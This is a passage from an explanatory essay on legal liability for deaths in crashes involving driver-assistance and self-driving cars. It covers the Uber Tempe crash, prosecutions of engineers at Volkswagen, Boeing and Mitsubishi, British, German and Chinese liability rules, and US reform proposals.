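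Hardly any engineer could pay the compensation that Tesla owes in the Key Largo case, and the employer may have to cover an employee's share. California, for example, requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur by doing their jobs. Where the employer pays, adding an engineer to the lawsuit would bring the family no extra money.

Executives' conduct can matter even when the company is the only defendant. In Florida, a company can owe punitive damages for an employee's misconduct if its officers or managers knowingly condoned it. Lawyers therefore have good reason to investigate executives even if they don't sue them.

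Justine Saint Amour sued Tesla after her Cybertruck hit a barrier on a Houston overpass in August 2025. She accused the company of negligently hiring Elon Musk and keeping him as chief executive, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybertruck owner sues over FSD crash, alleges ‘negligent’ retention of Musk* (2026). She also alleged that Musk had overruled engineers who wanted to add radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Her claim treats Musk as an unfit employee, so in practice it blames Tesla's board for failing to control him. Nobody died in the crash, and the allegations are unproven. If Musk did overrule the engineers, that would help them, because it would mean they had raised the danger.

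### When an employee can be liable too

People are liable for their own carelessness or fraud even when they act for an employer. In *White v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2005), a Florida appeals court explained that an officer or employee must be personally at fault to be liable, and that general administrative responsibility is not enough. A chief executive is not liable for a braking flaw merely because he runs the company, but he might be if he knew about it and ordered the release himself. An engineer could also argue that he owed a duty of care only to his employer, not to strangers on the road.

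At least one family has sued a Tesla engineer by name. Jason Bolton, 49, died in July 2023 when his Model 3 overturned in Santa Clara County, California. His wife and two daughters sued both Tesla and Ashok Elluswamy, who led the company's Autopilot software team. They alleged that Autopilot had malfunctioned and that Tesla had misrepresented what it could do. To win against Elluswamy, they would have to connect him personally with the malfunction or the misleading claims. They may also have named him to keep the case in state court, because a company can often move a lawsuit to federal court, but usually not if a claimant and a defendant are from the same state.

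Fraud is the more promising claim against an executive, because it rests on his own statements. Nathan Blaine lost his wife, two daughters and son-in-law in 2023 when their Model X veered into the path of a truck in Idaho. In his lawsuit, he accused Tesla and Musk of "intentionally misrepresenting the safety of their vehicles", according to Electrek's *Tesla sued over family killed in tragic Model X crash* (2026). Such an accusation doesn't necessarily make Musk a defendant. The Mendoza family also based much of its case on his statements, but the defendant was Tesla.

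Lawyers usually want to question an executive under oath to prove that he knew his statements were false. Courts often shield senior executives from such questioning if other people can supply the information. A Florida judge ruled in 2022 that Musk did not have to give evidence before trial in the suit over Jeremy Banner's death, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. In the suit over Walter Huang's death, Judge Evette Pennypacker told the family's lawyers to build more of their case before seeking Musk's testimony. Doris Cheng, one of the lawyers, had argued that without it nobody could know whether any data supported his claims about Autopilot. Pennypacker later tentatively ordered a short interview, after Tesla's lawyers suggested that recordings of Musk's statements might be deepfakes, but the case settled before trial.

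Investors have sued Tesla's executives personally, with little success. CarExpert reported that a judge dismissed a suit against Musk and two finance chiefs over claims about self-driving. She held that Musk's "hands-on" management did not mean he knew more than he had disclosed. A bereaved family would face the same difficulty, because a reputation for involvement in everything is weak evidence that someone knew about a particular fault.

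### What a prosecutor would have to prove

In most states, a prosecutor who charges an engineer with manslaughter must prove that the engineer himself was reckless, just as with a driver. A court cannot convict him on the basis of his colleagues' recklessness. Nor is it enough that he knew the software had limits, since everyone who works on such software knows that. The evidence would be much stronger if he had received an email saying that the car kept failing to detect pedestrians in tests and had then decided to release it anyway. Arizona also has a lesser offence, negligent homicide, for someone who should have recognised the risk but did not.

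The prosecutor must also prove that the engineer's own decision caused the death. As with a driver's conduct, it need not be the only cause. But if five managers unanimously approved a release, each could say that his vote made no difference. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1990, in a case about managers who had jointly decided not to recall a leather spray that was damaging customers' lungs.

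A few American offences do not require personal knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. That rule comes from food and drug law, and federal vehicle safety law has no equivalent. Vehicle safety law allows up to 15 years in prison for misleading NHTSA about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone, but only if the person intended to mislead.

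Companies can also commit crimes, although a court can only fine or supervise them. Under federal law, a company can be guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Arizona's rule is narrower for most felonies. Prosecutors generally have to show that the directors or a senior manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime, so even a case against the company depends on what particular people did.

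### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 from Uber's self-driving unit was approaching at about 44 mph. Uber was testing an automated system that was meant to eventually drive without a human, so this was not a Level 2 feature. Because the software was unfinished, Uber employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit in the driver's seat and take over when necessary. Her job was much like that of a driver using Autopilot.

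The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed what happened from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Its prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
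| 5.2 | Unknown object | Would stay where it was |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Would stay still, then would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path, but the software suppressed braking for one second |
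| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object and did not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had good reason to expect such crossings, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators regularly encountered people crossing there.

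Vasquez looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the impact and kept looking down for about five. She grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the crash.

### The choices Uber had made

Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could still avoid a collision after the delay, it would brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise it would slow only gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

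Braking at that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car to under 20 mph by the time it hit Herzberg, if the brakes had reached full force immediately. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the car would have slowed less, but the braking might still have saved her life.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests, because their radar might interfere with its sensors. Volvo's simulations suggested that those systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed its radar frequency so that its system and Volvo's could run together. This shows that the fix was feasible, though it may have been less obvious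 before the crash.

Because Uber had reduced the car's own protections, it relied more on the operator, but it had also made the operator's job harder. At first it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record how the software behaved. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. Some employees had reportedly told managers that a lone operator would struggle to stay alert.

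Managers also had evidence that operators were breaking the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber's cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. She had spent nearly a third of her last trip looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds.

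The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's light oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine.

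### Who answered for it

The prosecutor in Maricopa County had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so the case went to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

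In her letter, Polk cleared the company but did not mention its managers or engineers. She made her decision more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety culture. The report's evidence might not have changed her mind. Uber had trained its operators for at least three weeks, banned phones and dismissed people for using them, which makes it harder to prove that a senior manager was grossly negligent. Without her reasons, nobody outside her office can tell whether she thought the evidence was too weak or the law too narrow. *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019) reported that Uber's executives were still trying to resolve a long list of federal investigations.

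Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reported that the court could reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame, and that a crash was inevitable without a second employee in the car. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

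What Vasquez had been looking at remained in dispute. Police records showed that her phone was streaming the television show *The Voice* throughout the trip. Her lawyers said this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another. If so, she was still not watching the road, but Uber would deserve more of the blame for expecting her to handle messages while supervising the car.

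Vasquez was at fault. Unlike an ordinary Tesla owner, she was trained and paid to watch the road. But her case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than McGee's does, because Uber had decided how she worked and removed several protections against her mistakes. Prosecutors punished only her, although she had less power to change the system than anyone else whose decisions contributed to the death. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune (2019) reported, and Arizona's governor stopped the company's tests in the state.

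Prosecutors did pursue an engineer from the same unit, but for stealing a trade secret from Google, his previous employer. Anthony Levandowski, who had led the unit until 2017, pleaded guilty in 2020. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

### Engineers and companies prosecuted elsewhere

Prosecutors have charged engineers, but usually for deceiving someone. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and cut its pollution only then. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty in the United States and was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2017. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, was sentenced to seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to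 prison.

Those convictions are a poor guide to a crash like McGee's. The designers of the Volkswagen software intended it to cheat, and it worked as they intended. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the extra pollution had killed any particular person. An engineer who designs weak driver monitoring may badly misjudge the risk, but he has no comparable plan to deceive unless he lies about it afterwards.

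The Boeing prosecution shows that deception can be hard to prove too. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Prosecutors accused Mark Forkner, formerly Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, of misleading the regulator about that software. They charged him with defrauding the airlines that bought the aircraft, not with causing the deaths. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about an important change and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Forkner had not designed the software, and no Boeing engineer or senior executive stood trial over the crashes. Boeing had already agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge against the company.

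In 1978, a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind in Indiana, the fuel tank caught fire and three teenagers died. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, which carried a maximum fine of $30,000, and the company was the only defendant. The car dated from 1973, before the relevant law existed, so much of the case concerned whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners in the 41 days between the law taking effect and the crash. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. The verdict therefore did not settle whether designing the fuel tank that way was a crime, and it did not establish that engineers are immune.

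In 2012 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two former Mitsubishi quality managers over the death of a woman in Yokohama. She was walking with her children in 2002 when a wheel came off a Mitsubishi truck and killed her. The managers were convicted because they had not arranged a recall after a similar failure on a bus in 1999. Their offence, professional negligence causing death, does not require proof of conscious recklessness. The case is the closest precedent for prosecuting people who leave a known driver-assistance flaw in place, but it involved a part that broke, and no driver's carelessness contributed to the death.

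American prosecutors have been more cautious with car executives. In 2015 General Motors admitted concealing a faulty ignition switch, which a compensation fund linked to 124 deaths, and agreed to pay $900 million. The company had dismissed 15 employees, but prosecutors charged none of them. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, admitted in 2024 that it had given regulators a false report about a car that dragged a pedestrian, who survived, along a San Francisco street. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and had already dismissed nine senior managers. These cases suggest that American prosecutors rarely treat a dangerous vehicle design as a crime by the individuals who chose it.

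### Licences and professional codes

A licensing body can revoke an engineer's licence without proving a crime. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. Prosecutors charged nobody, but Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the structural design, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan. The state could do this because engineers who approve plans for buildings must be licensed.

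Most people who design cars don't need an engineering licence. Florida exempts a manufacturer's full-time employees who design its products, and California has a similar exemption for industrial companies. The usual justification is that the company already answers for the product and checks its employees' work. Uber's example weakens that argument because it shows that a company can put unfinished software on public roads without having anyone whose main job is safety.

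Software engineers rarely have licences, even where they are available. The national body that runs the licensing exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Reviving the exam would achieve little unless the law also required a licensed engineer to approve safety-critical software. That engineer could refuse to sign, and a manager who wanted to release the software would have to find another engineer willing to risk their licence. But one person would find it harder to vouch for a large neural network than for a walkway, and companies could use the signature to choose who takes the blame.

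Voluntary codes already contain the right duties. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), members must report signs of risk that might cause harm, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) requires its members to put public safety first and promptly disclose dangers. A joint code for software engineers goes further, requiring them to approve software only if they have good grounds to believe it is safe. But the codes bind only people who choose to join, and the most serious penalty is expulsion, which does not have to end an engineer's employment. Engineers who follow the code may lose their jobs for doing so.

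### Whistle-blowers

Five days before Herzberg's death, an Uber manager named Robbie Miller warned executives and lawyers by email that the test cars were often having accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained. He recommended putting two people in every car and cutting the fleet sharply, according to The Information, a technology news site that published the email's contents that December. A prosecutor would need evidence like this to show that a particular executive knew of a danger. Miller's superiors had little time to act on his warning, but a later crash would have been much harder to excuse.

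Tesla employees have taken risks to speak publicly. John Bernal, who tested driver-assistance software for the company, posted videos of Full Self-Driving Beta making mistakes in his own car, including one in which it hit a bollard. Tesla dismissed him in 2022, and he said managers had cited the videos. Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla technician in Norway, gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt internal files that included thousands of customer complaints about unexpected acceleration and braking. Tesla accused the source of stealing data.

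Federal law forbids car-industry employers to dismiss or otherwise retaliate against employees who report safety defects. NHTSA can also pay these employees between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. It made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who had reported engine faults. Hyundai had dismissed him about five years earlier, in 2016.

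NHTSA's whistleblower rewards work less well for driver assistance. The agency pays for information about a recall only if there is also a large penalty, and Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall involved no such penalty. An engineer may also find it hard to show that weak driver monitoring is a defect when no federal standard covers it. Rewarding information that leads to any major safety recall, with or without a penalty, would help, but it would need a source of funding.

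### Should more individuals face punishment?

The case for personal liability is strongest where a company treats damages as a business cost. Shareholders pay the damages, sometimes years after the people responsible have collected their bonuses and left. A company can reimburse an executive's legal costs, but he would have to serve any prison sentence himself. Fairness is another reason for personal liability, because it is hard to justify convicting Vasquez for looking away while ignoring the people who knew that operators looked away and still removed the second person from the car.

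More prosecutions would not necessarily reach executives. Junior engineers leave a record of what they changed in the code and when, while an executive may only have asked for more cars on the road by the end of the year. A prosecutor who needs proof of personal knowledge may therefore find it easier to charge the engineer. Forkner's lawyers made a similar complaint about Boeing, and the jury's quick acquittal suggests it was not persuaded that he was the right person to blame.

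The threat of prosecution could also keep people quiet. Uber gave the NTSB detailed data and changed its software, staffing and management after the crash. Engineers who feared prison might have refused to answer questions, as their lawyers would have advised. To encourage candour, American aviation regulators usually waive the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. The objection is plausible but unproven, because nobody has measured how much less candid carmakers would be if prosecutors charged their engineers more often.

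Punishing people only for risks they knew about gives them a reason not to look for risks. Uber's lack of a safety division may have made its road tests more dangerous while leaving less written evidence that any manager understood the danger. Executives should be held responsible for failing to set up basic checks as well as for ignoring the results. Arizona's negligent homicide law allows this in principle, since it covers gross failures to notice a risk.

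The best candidates for prosecution are people who lie to regulators about a danger, or who choose not to fix a specific, documented danger when they have the authority and the fix is cheap. An engineer who makes an honest mistake, or who objects and is overruled, should not be among them. It would be difficult to convict anyone at Tesla under that standard for the Key Largo crash, because the trial record made public so far does not establish who decided against limiting Autopilot to suitable roads, or what that person had been told.

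## Which laws and proposals assign responsibility differently?

When a car kills a bystander in Britain or Germany, a motor insurer usually pays the family's losses, and nobody has to prove that the software was defective. American families often have to sue the carmaker because the driver's insurance is too small to cover their losses. Britain and Germany have passed laws that relax the driver's duties while a car drives itself, but those laws don't cover Level 2 features. In all the countries below, a driver who stops supervising Autopilot or a similar feature can still face prosecution.

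| Country and feature | Who pays a dead bystander's family | Who is most exposed to prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Level 2 | The driver's insurer, often up to a low limit, and the maker if the family proves a defect or negligence | The driver |
| Britain, Level 2 | The driver's insurer, with no upper limit | The driver, even for ordinary carelessness |
| Britain, authorised self-driving | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the maker | A company that misled the government about safety, and some of its managers |
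| Germany, Level 2 | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault, up to €5 million | The driver, even for ordinary carelessness |
| Germany, Level 3 | The same, up to €10 million | The driver, if he was not ready to take over |
| China, Level 2 | A compulsory insurer up to a low limit, then the driver's side | The driver |

### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

British drivers must carry unlimited insurance against killing or injuring other people. If a driver using a Level 2 feature looks down at his phone and kills a pedestrian, his insurer pays. When McGee crashed, Florida did not require most drivers to insure against injuring others.

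This system requires a careless driver, and there may not be one if the car was driving itself. Parliament addressed that problem in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under the 2022 text of its first part, *Automated vehicles*, the insurer must pay for a death or injury if an insured car at least partly caused the accident while driving itself. The family does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect.

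After settling the claim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else liable to the family, such as the manufacturer. The dispute over the software is then between two companies that can afford engineers, and the family does not have to wait for the result. An insurer can refuse to pay a policyholder who altered the software or ignored an update he should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay an injured bystander, but may be able to reclaim the money from that policyholder.

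The rule is very good for victims, but it may put less pressure on carmakers than its supporters hope. To recover its money, an insurer still has to prove a defect or negligence. If that costs more than the claim is worth, the insurer will probably absorb the loss and raise premiums, leaving owners to pay for the carmaker's mistakes.

The 2018 Act covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and only while nobody needs to monitor them, so it would not have applied to McGee's car.

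### Who Britain would punish

British prosecutors have an easier task against a Level 2 driver than most American prosecutors do, because causing death by careless driving requires no gross negligence or recklessness. That offence carries up to five years in prison, and causing death by dangerous driving can carry a life sentence.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility differently for cars that the government authorises as self-driving. Such a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene. A Level 2 car cannot qualify, because its driver has to watch the road.

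In an authorised car, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" while the feature is on. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives him immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. He must still be fit to drive, so the immunity doesn't cover drunkenness. It also ends if the car prompts him to take over and he doesn't do so by the deadline. But the car must be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond. If it fails to do so and someone dies as a result, he keeps his immunity.

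In the Card Sound Road case, Tesla said that McGee was responsible for deciding where to use Autopilot. British law also takes a very different approach to this problem. A user-in-charge who uses a feature outside its authorised locations loses his immunity only if he knows that someone, himself included, deliberately tampered with the car to make this possible. If the software lets him switch the feature on in the wrong place, he keeps his immunity.

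Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually expected to be its maker or software developer. This company is responsible for keeping the car safe and legal. If the car breaks a traffic law, the government can order the company to prevent similar violations or compensate road users, and can suspend the authorisation.

The Act's harshest penalties for companies concern safety information. A company that gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it had to provide, commits an offence unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. An individual convicted of this offence can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

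If a company commits the offence, a senior manager who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty. The government can also require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for its safety information, and that person is guilty too unless he proves he took all reasonable precautions. As the Act is worded, the manager and the nominated person could apparently both face the 14-year maximum sentence after a death.

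This partly solves a problem that has frustrated American prosecutors. The comparable American offence requires proof that someone intended to mislead NHTSA, while British law requires the company and its nominated individual to show that they were careful. The British government can also summon employees for interview and search a company's premises. But a company that honestly reports a poor design commits none of these offences. After a death, prosecutors would have to use older laws such as corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part.

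The nominated individual could also become a crumple zone. A company could give the job to a middle manager who signs the reports but cannot delay a release. The requirement that he consent to the nomination protects him only modestly, since refusing might end his career.

### How much of the British system is in force

Nobody yet has the immunity that the 2024 Act provides, because the government cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles has taken effect. The government's consultation on a draft statement closed on 9 September 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including authorisation.

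Rules on permits for driverless taxis and buses came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). In October, however, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

For Level 2 cars, the most important part of the reform restricts advertising. From 7 January 2027, companies marketing a car to British users may not use eight terms, including "self-driving", "autonomous" and "driverless", unless the government has listed or authorised the car. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) explained that the aim is to stop drivers misunderstanding their cars or relying too heavily on them.

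The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would almost certainly break this rule. "Autopilot" is not on the list, but a separate offence covers any business communication likely to make users think that an unauthorised car can safely and legally drive itself. Simmons & Simmons pointed out that a company can commit that offence without using any of the eight terms. Prosecutors will not have to find anyone who relied on the advertisement.

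### Germany's strict liability for keepers

Germany's *Road Traffic Act* makes the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, liable for deaths and injuries that its operation causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. There is a narrow exception for force majeure. The driver is also liable unless he was not at fault. Since keepers must have insurance, a bystander's family can normally collect compensation whether or not the driver-assistance feature was on.

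A 2017 reform added rules for highly and fully automated driving but mainly preserved this framework, according to *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (2018). For such driving, the reform doubled the maximum a keeper owes without fault, from €5 million to €10 million for all the people killed or injured in one event. The cap for Level 2 remains €5 million. A family with larger losses can still sue the driver or the maker under the ordinary rules on fault and defective products.

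A person who was operating the car cannot use the rule to claim for their own injuries, whereas Britain's 2018 Act generally lets an insured user claim.

German law also distinguishes between Level 2 and Level 3 when deciding who was careless. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a Level 2 driver must supervise permanently, while a Level 3 driver may turn his attention elsewhere if he can still retake control when necessary, although he legally remains the driver. A document of the Bundestag, the German parliament, confirms that looking away while using a mere assistance system can count as negligence.

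In Germany, negligent homicide requires only ordinary carelessness and carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can charge an engineer with the same offence. Courts cannot convict a company of a crime, though authorities can fine it. The law firm CMS noted that criminal liability for defective products is well established in Germany, but that nobody has yet clarified how it applies to autonomous driving.

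Since 2021, German law has also allowed Level 4 vehicles with no driver on board in approved areas. A "technical supervisor" must monitor such a vehicle remotely and deactivate it if there is trouble. The supervisor can be liable for their own negligence but does not have a driver's liability. These rules have had little practical testing because the move from trials to regular operation had stalled by February 2026, according to *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a paper from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association.

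Germany's new product liability act, which implements the EU directive, will strengthen claims against manufacturers without replacing claims against keepers. Heise's *Justice Ministry* describes an example from a draft, in which a robotic car crashes because a connected navigation service fails. The carmaker and the navigation provider would both be liable, alongside the keeper and the driver.

Bereaved families in Europe receive compensation more reliably than those in the United States, but they receive far less. The Florida jury valued the grief of Naibel Benavides's parents at $59 million. In England they could have claimed nothing for grief, because parents receive the fixed bereavement payment only if the child was under 18, and she was 22. German law entitles parents to compensation whatever the child's age, but the usual amount is around €10,000 each. German courts don't award punitive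 damages, and English courts rarely do.

These differences reduce both a family's compensation and a carmaker's incentive to prevent deaths. A company facing a claim for funeral costs and lost financial support stands to lose little money over a single death. Germany and Britain can accept this more easily than the United States because their regulators must approve cars before carmakers can sell them.

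### China after the Xiaomi crash

China has focused on regulating Level 2 features directly. It tightened its rules after a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province on 29 March 2025, killing three university students in the car.

According to Xiaomi's published log, the car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) with its highway assistance on. Roadworks had closed its lane. The car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the warning, and its last recorded speed was 97 km/h (60 mph). The log also showed alerts about distraction and about hands off the wheel, but the second came more than seven minutes before the crash.

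The SU7 driver reacted much faster than the average Tesla driver in the IIHS study but still could not avoid the barrier. Her quick reaction does not prove that she had been supervising properly, since a driver watching the road might have seen the roadworks earlier. But the feature was least useful when the road stopped being routine.

In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their driver-assistance features could do and to avoid terms such as "autonomous driving". It also told them not to use customers to test unfinished software. That goes further than anything American regulators have done about public betas. In September Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s and updated their software because their highway driver-assistance feature might not recognise or respond adequately to some unusual situations.

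The same month, the ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 features, planned to apply to new models from 2027. The draft set out performance tests and required carmakers to check both the driver's hands and gaze, so a sensor that only measured force on the steering wheel would not be enough. Carmakers would have to fix weak driver monitoring before sale, whereas American families have had to argue about it after a death.

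If the SU7 had killed a road worker, compulsory insurance would have paid first, but it covers only 180,000 yuan (about $25,000) for a death. The driver's side must pay the rest if the pedestrian was not at fault, so families often depend on the extra insurance that many drivers buy. Families can also sue the maker over a defect, and Chinese law allows punitive damages if the maker knowingly kept selling a defective product and someone died.

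Chinese criminal law still focuses on the driver. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a drunk man who had switched on driver assistance, used a device to imitate hands on the wheel and slept in the passenger seat. Under the ruling he was still the driver, and the court's guidance makes it hard for anyone else to argue that an assistance feature had taken over that role.

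### American bills in opposite directions

American legislators have proposed both increasing and reducing makers' liability. Florida's Senate Bill 1616, filed by Senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make "advanced driving systems" and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026. Electrek noted that Leek can file it again and is tentatively in line to become Senate president after the 2030 elections. It also reported that one of Tesla's lobbying firms had recently registered to work on liability for driver assistance.

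The bill would have given affected families little in return for what it took from them. Like the bill, Britain's rule that insurers pay first spares victims and users a dispute over who was driving, but it also guarantees that somebody pays. A state that protected makers without raising drivers' insurance requirements would leave some families with almost nothing.

Several federal proposals would instead place more responsibility on developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would add less in car crash cases than it might seem, because a car is already a product. It would help plaintiffs most when a company other than the carmaker developed the software.

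Senator Ed Markey's Stay in Your Lane Act, also from 2025, would require companies to define the roads and conditions in which automated driving is safe and keep their vehicles within them. If applied to Level 2 systems, this requirement would directly address Tesla's decision to let Autosteer run on Card Sound Road. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require makers of more highly automated vehicles to prepare a documented argument that the vehicles are safe. Because the bill focuses on those vehicles, it would do little about a crash like McGee's.

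### A duty of care for the computer driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and the safety researcher Philip Koopman have proposed treating the software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human. If the software ran a red light and killed someone, the manufacturer would be liable for negligence unless a careful human would have done the same. The victim's family would not have to examine source code or describe a better design, so an ordinary crash would not need a product liability case costing millions of dollars.

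This works very well for a car with no human driver. For shared driving, which they call the "awkward middle", Widen and Koopman would protect a person from blame for a short period after the car asks him to take over. One version of the proposal makes this period at least ten seconds, whereas McGee had 1.65 seconds after Autopilot shut itself off.

But the proposal is hard to apply to the Key Largo crash. A careful human would have stopped for the sign and the Tahoe, so the computer driver seems to fail the test. Tesla would reply that Autopilot was never supposed to stop at signs and that McGee knew this. A court would first have to decide which parts of the driving the computer had taken on, which is close to the argument about design and consumer expectations that Widen and Koopman hoped to avoid. The proposal fits Full Self-Driving (Supervised) better because that system responds to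 signs and traffic lights.

The proposal could also discourage drivers from supervising the system if it shifted too much responsibility to the company. A court could avoid this by holding both the driver and the company liable, since both can be at fault for the same crash.

### A fund paid for by makers

In a 2019 *Virginia Law Review* article, the American tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a more radical change. Makers of highly automated vehicles would finance a fund that paid for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation. Victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness, and in return they would give up most lawsuits against the makers. Abraham and Rabin thought the scheme should begin only when about a quarter of the vehicles on the road were highly automated.

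The fund would pay a bystander's family quickly and cost far less to run than lawsuits. If each company's contributions depended on its own record, it would have a financial reason to prevent crashes, including crashes nobody could prove were its fault. But a family would receive standard amounts, with limits on compensation for pain. The family would also lose the power to demand documents and question engineers under oath. Without a lawsuit, the public might never have learned what data McGee's car had recorded.

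Abraham and Rabin did not design the fund for Level 2, and extending it to Level 2 would be hard to justify. Tesla would pay in full for a driver who knowingly ignored 23 lockouts, and careful drivers would cover part of the cost through higher car prices. This has some merit, since Tesla could have restricted him. A fund that could reclaim some of its payments from reckless drivers would be fairer, although few of them could pay much.

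### Tracing fault, or leaving the law alone

A third proposal would give courts a better way to find the human decisions behind a machine's behaviour. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest examining what an AI system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care. They then map how the choices of developers, companies and users contributed to the harm. Only humans and organisations can be liable under this proposal, and the AI does not become a legal person.

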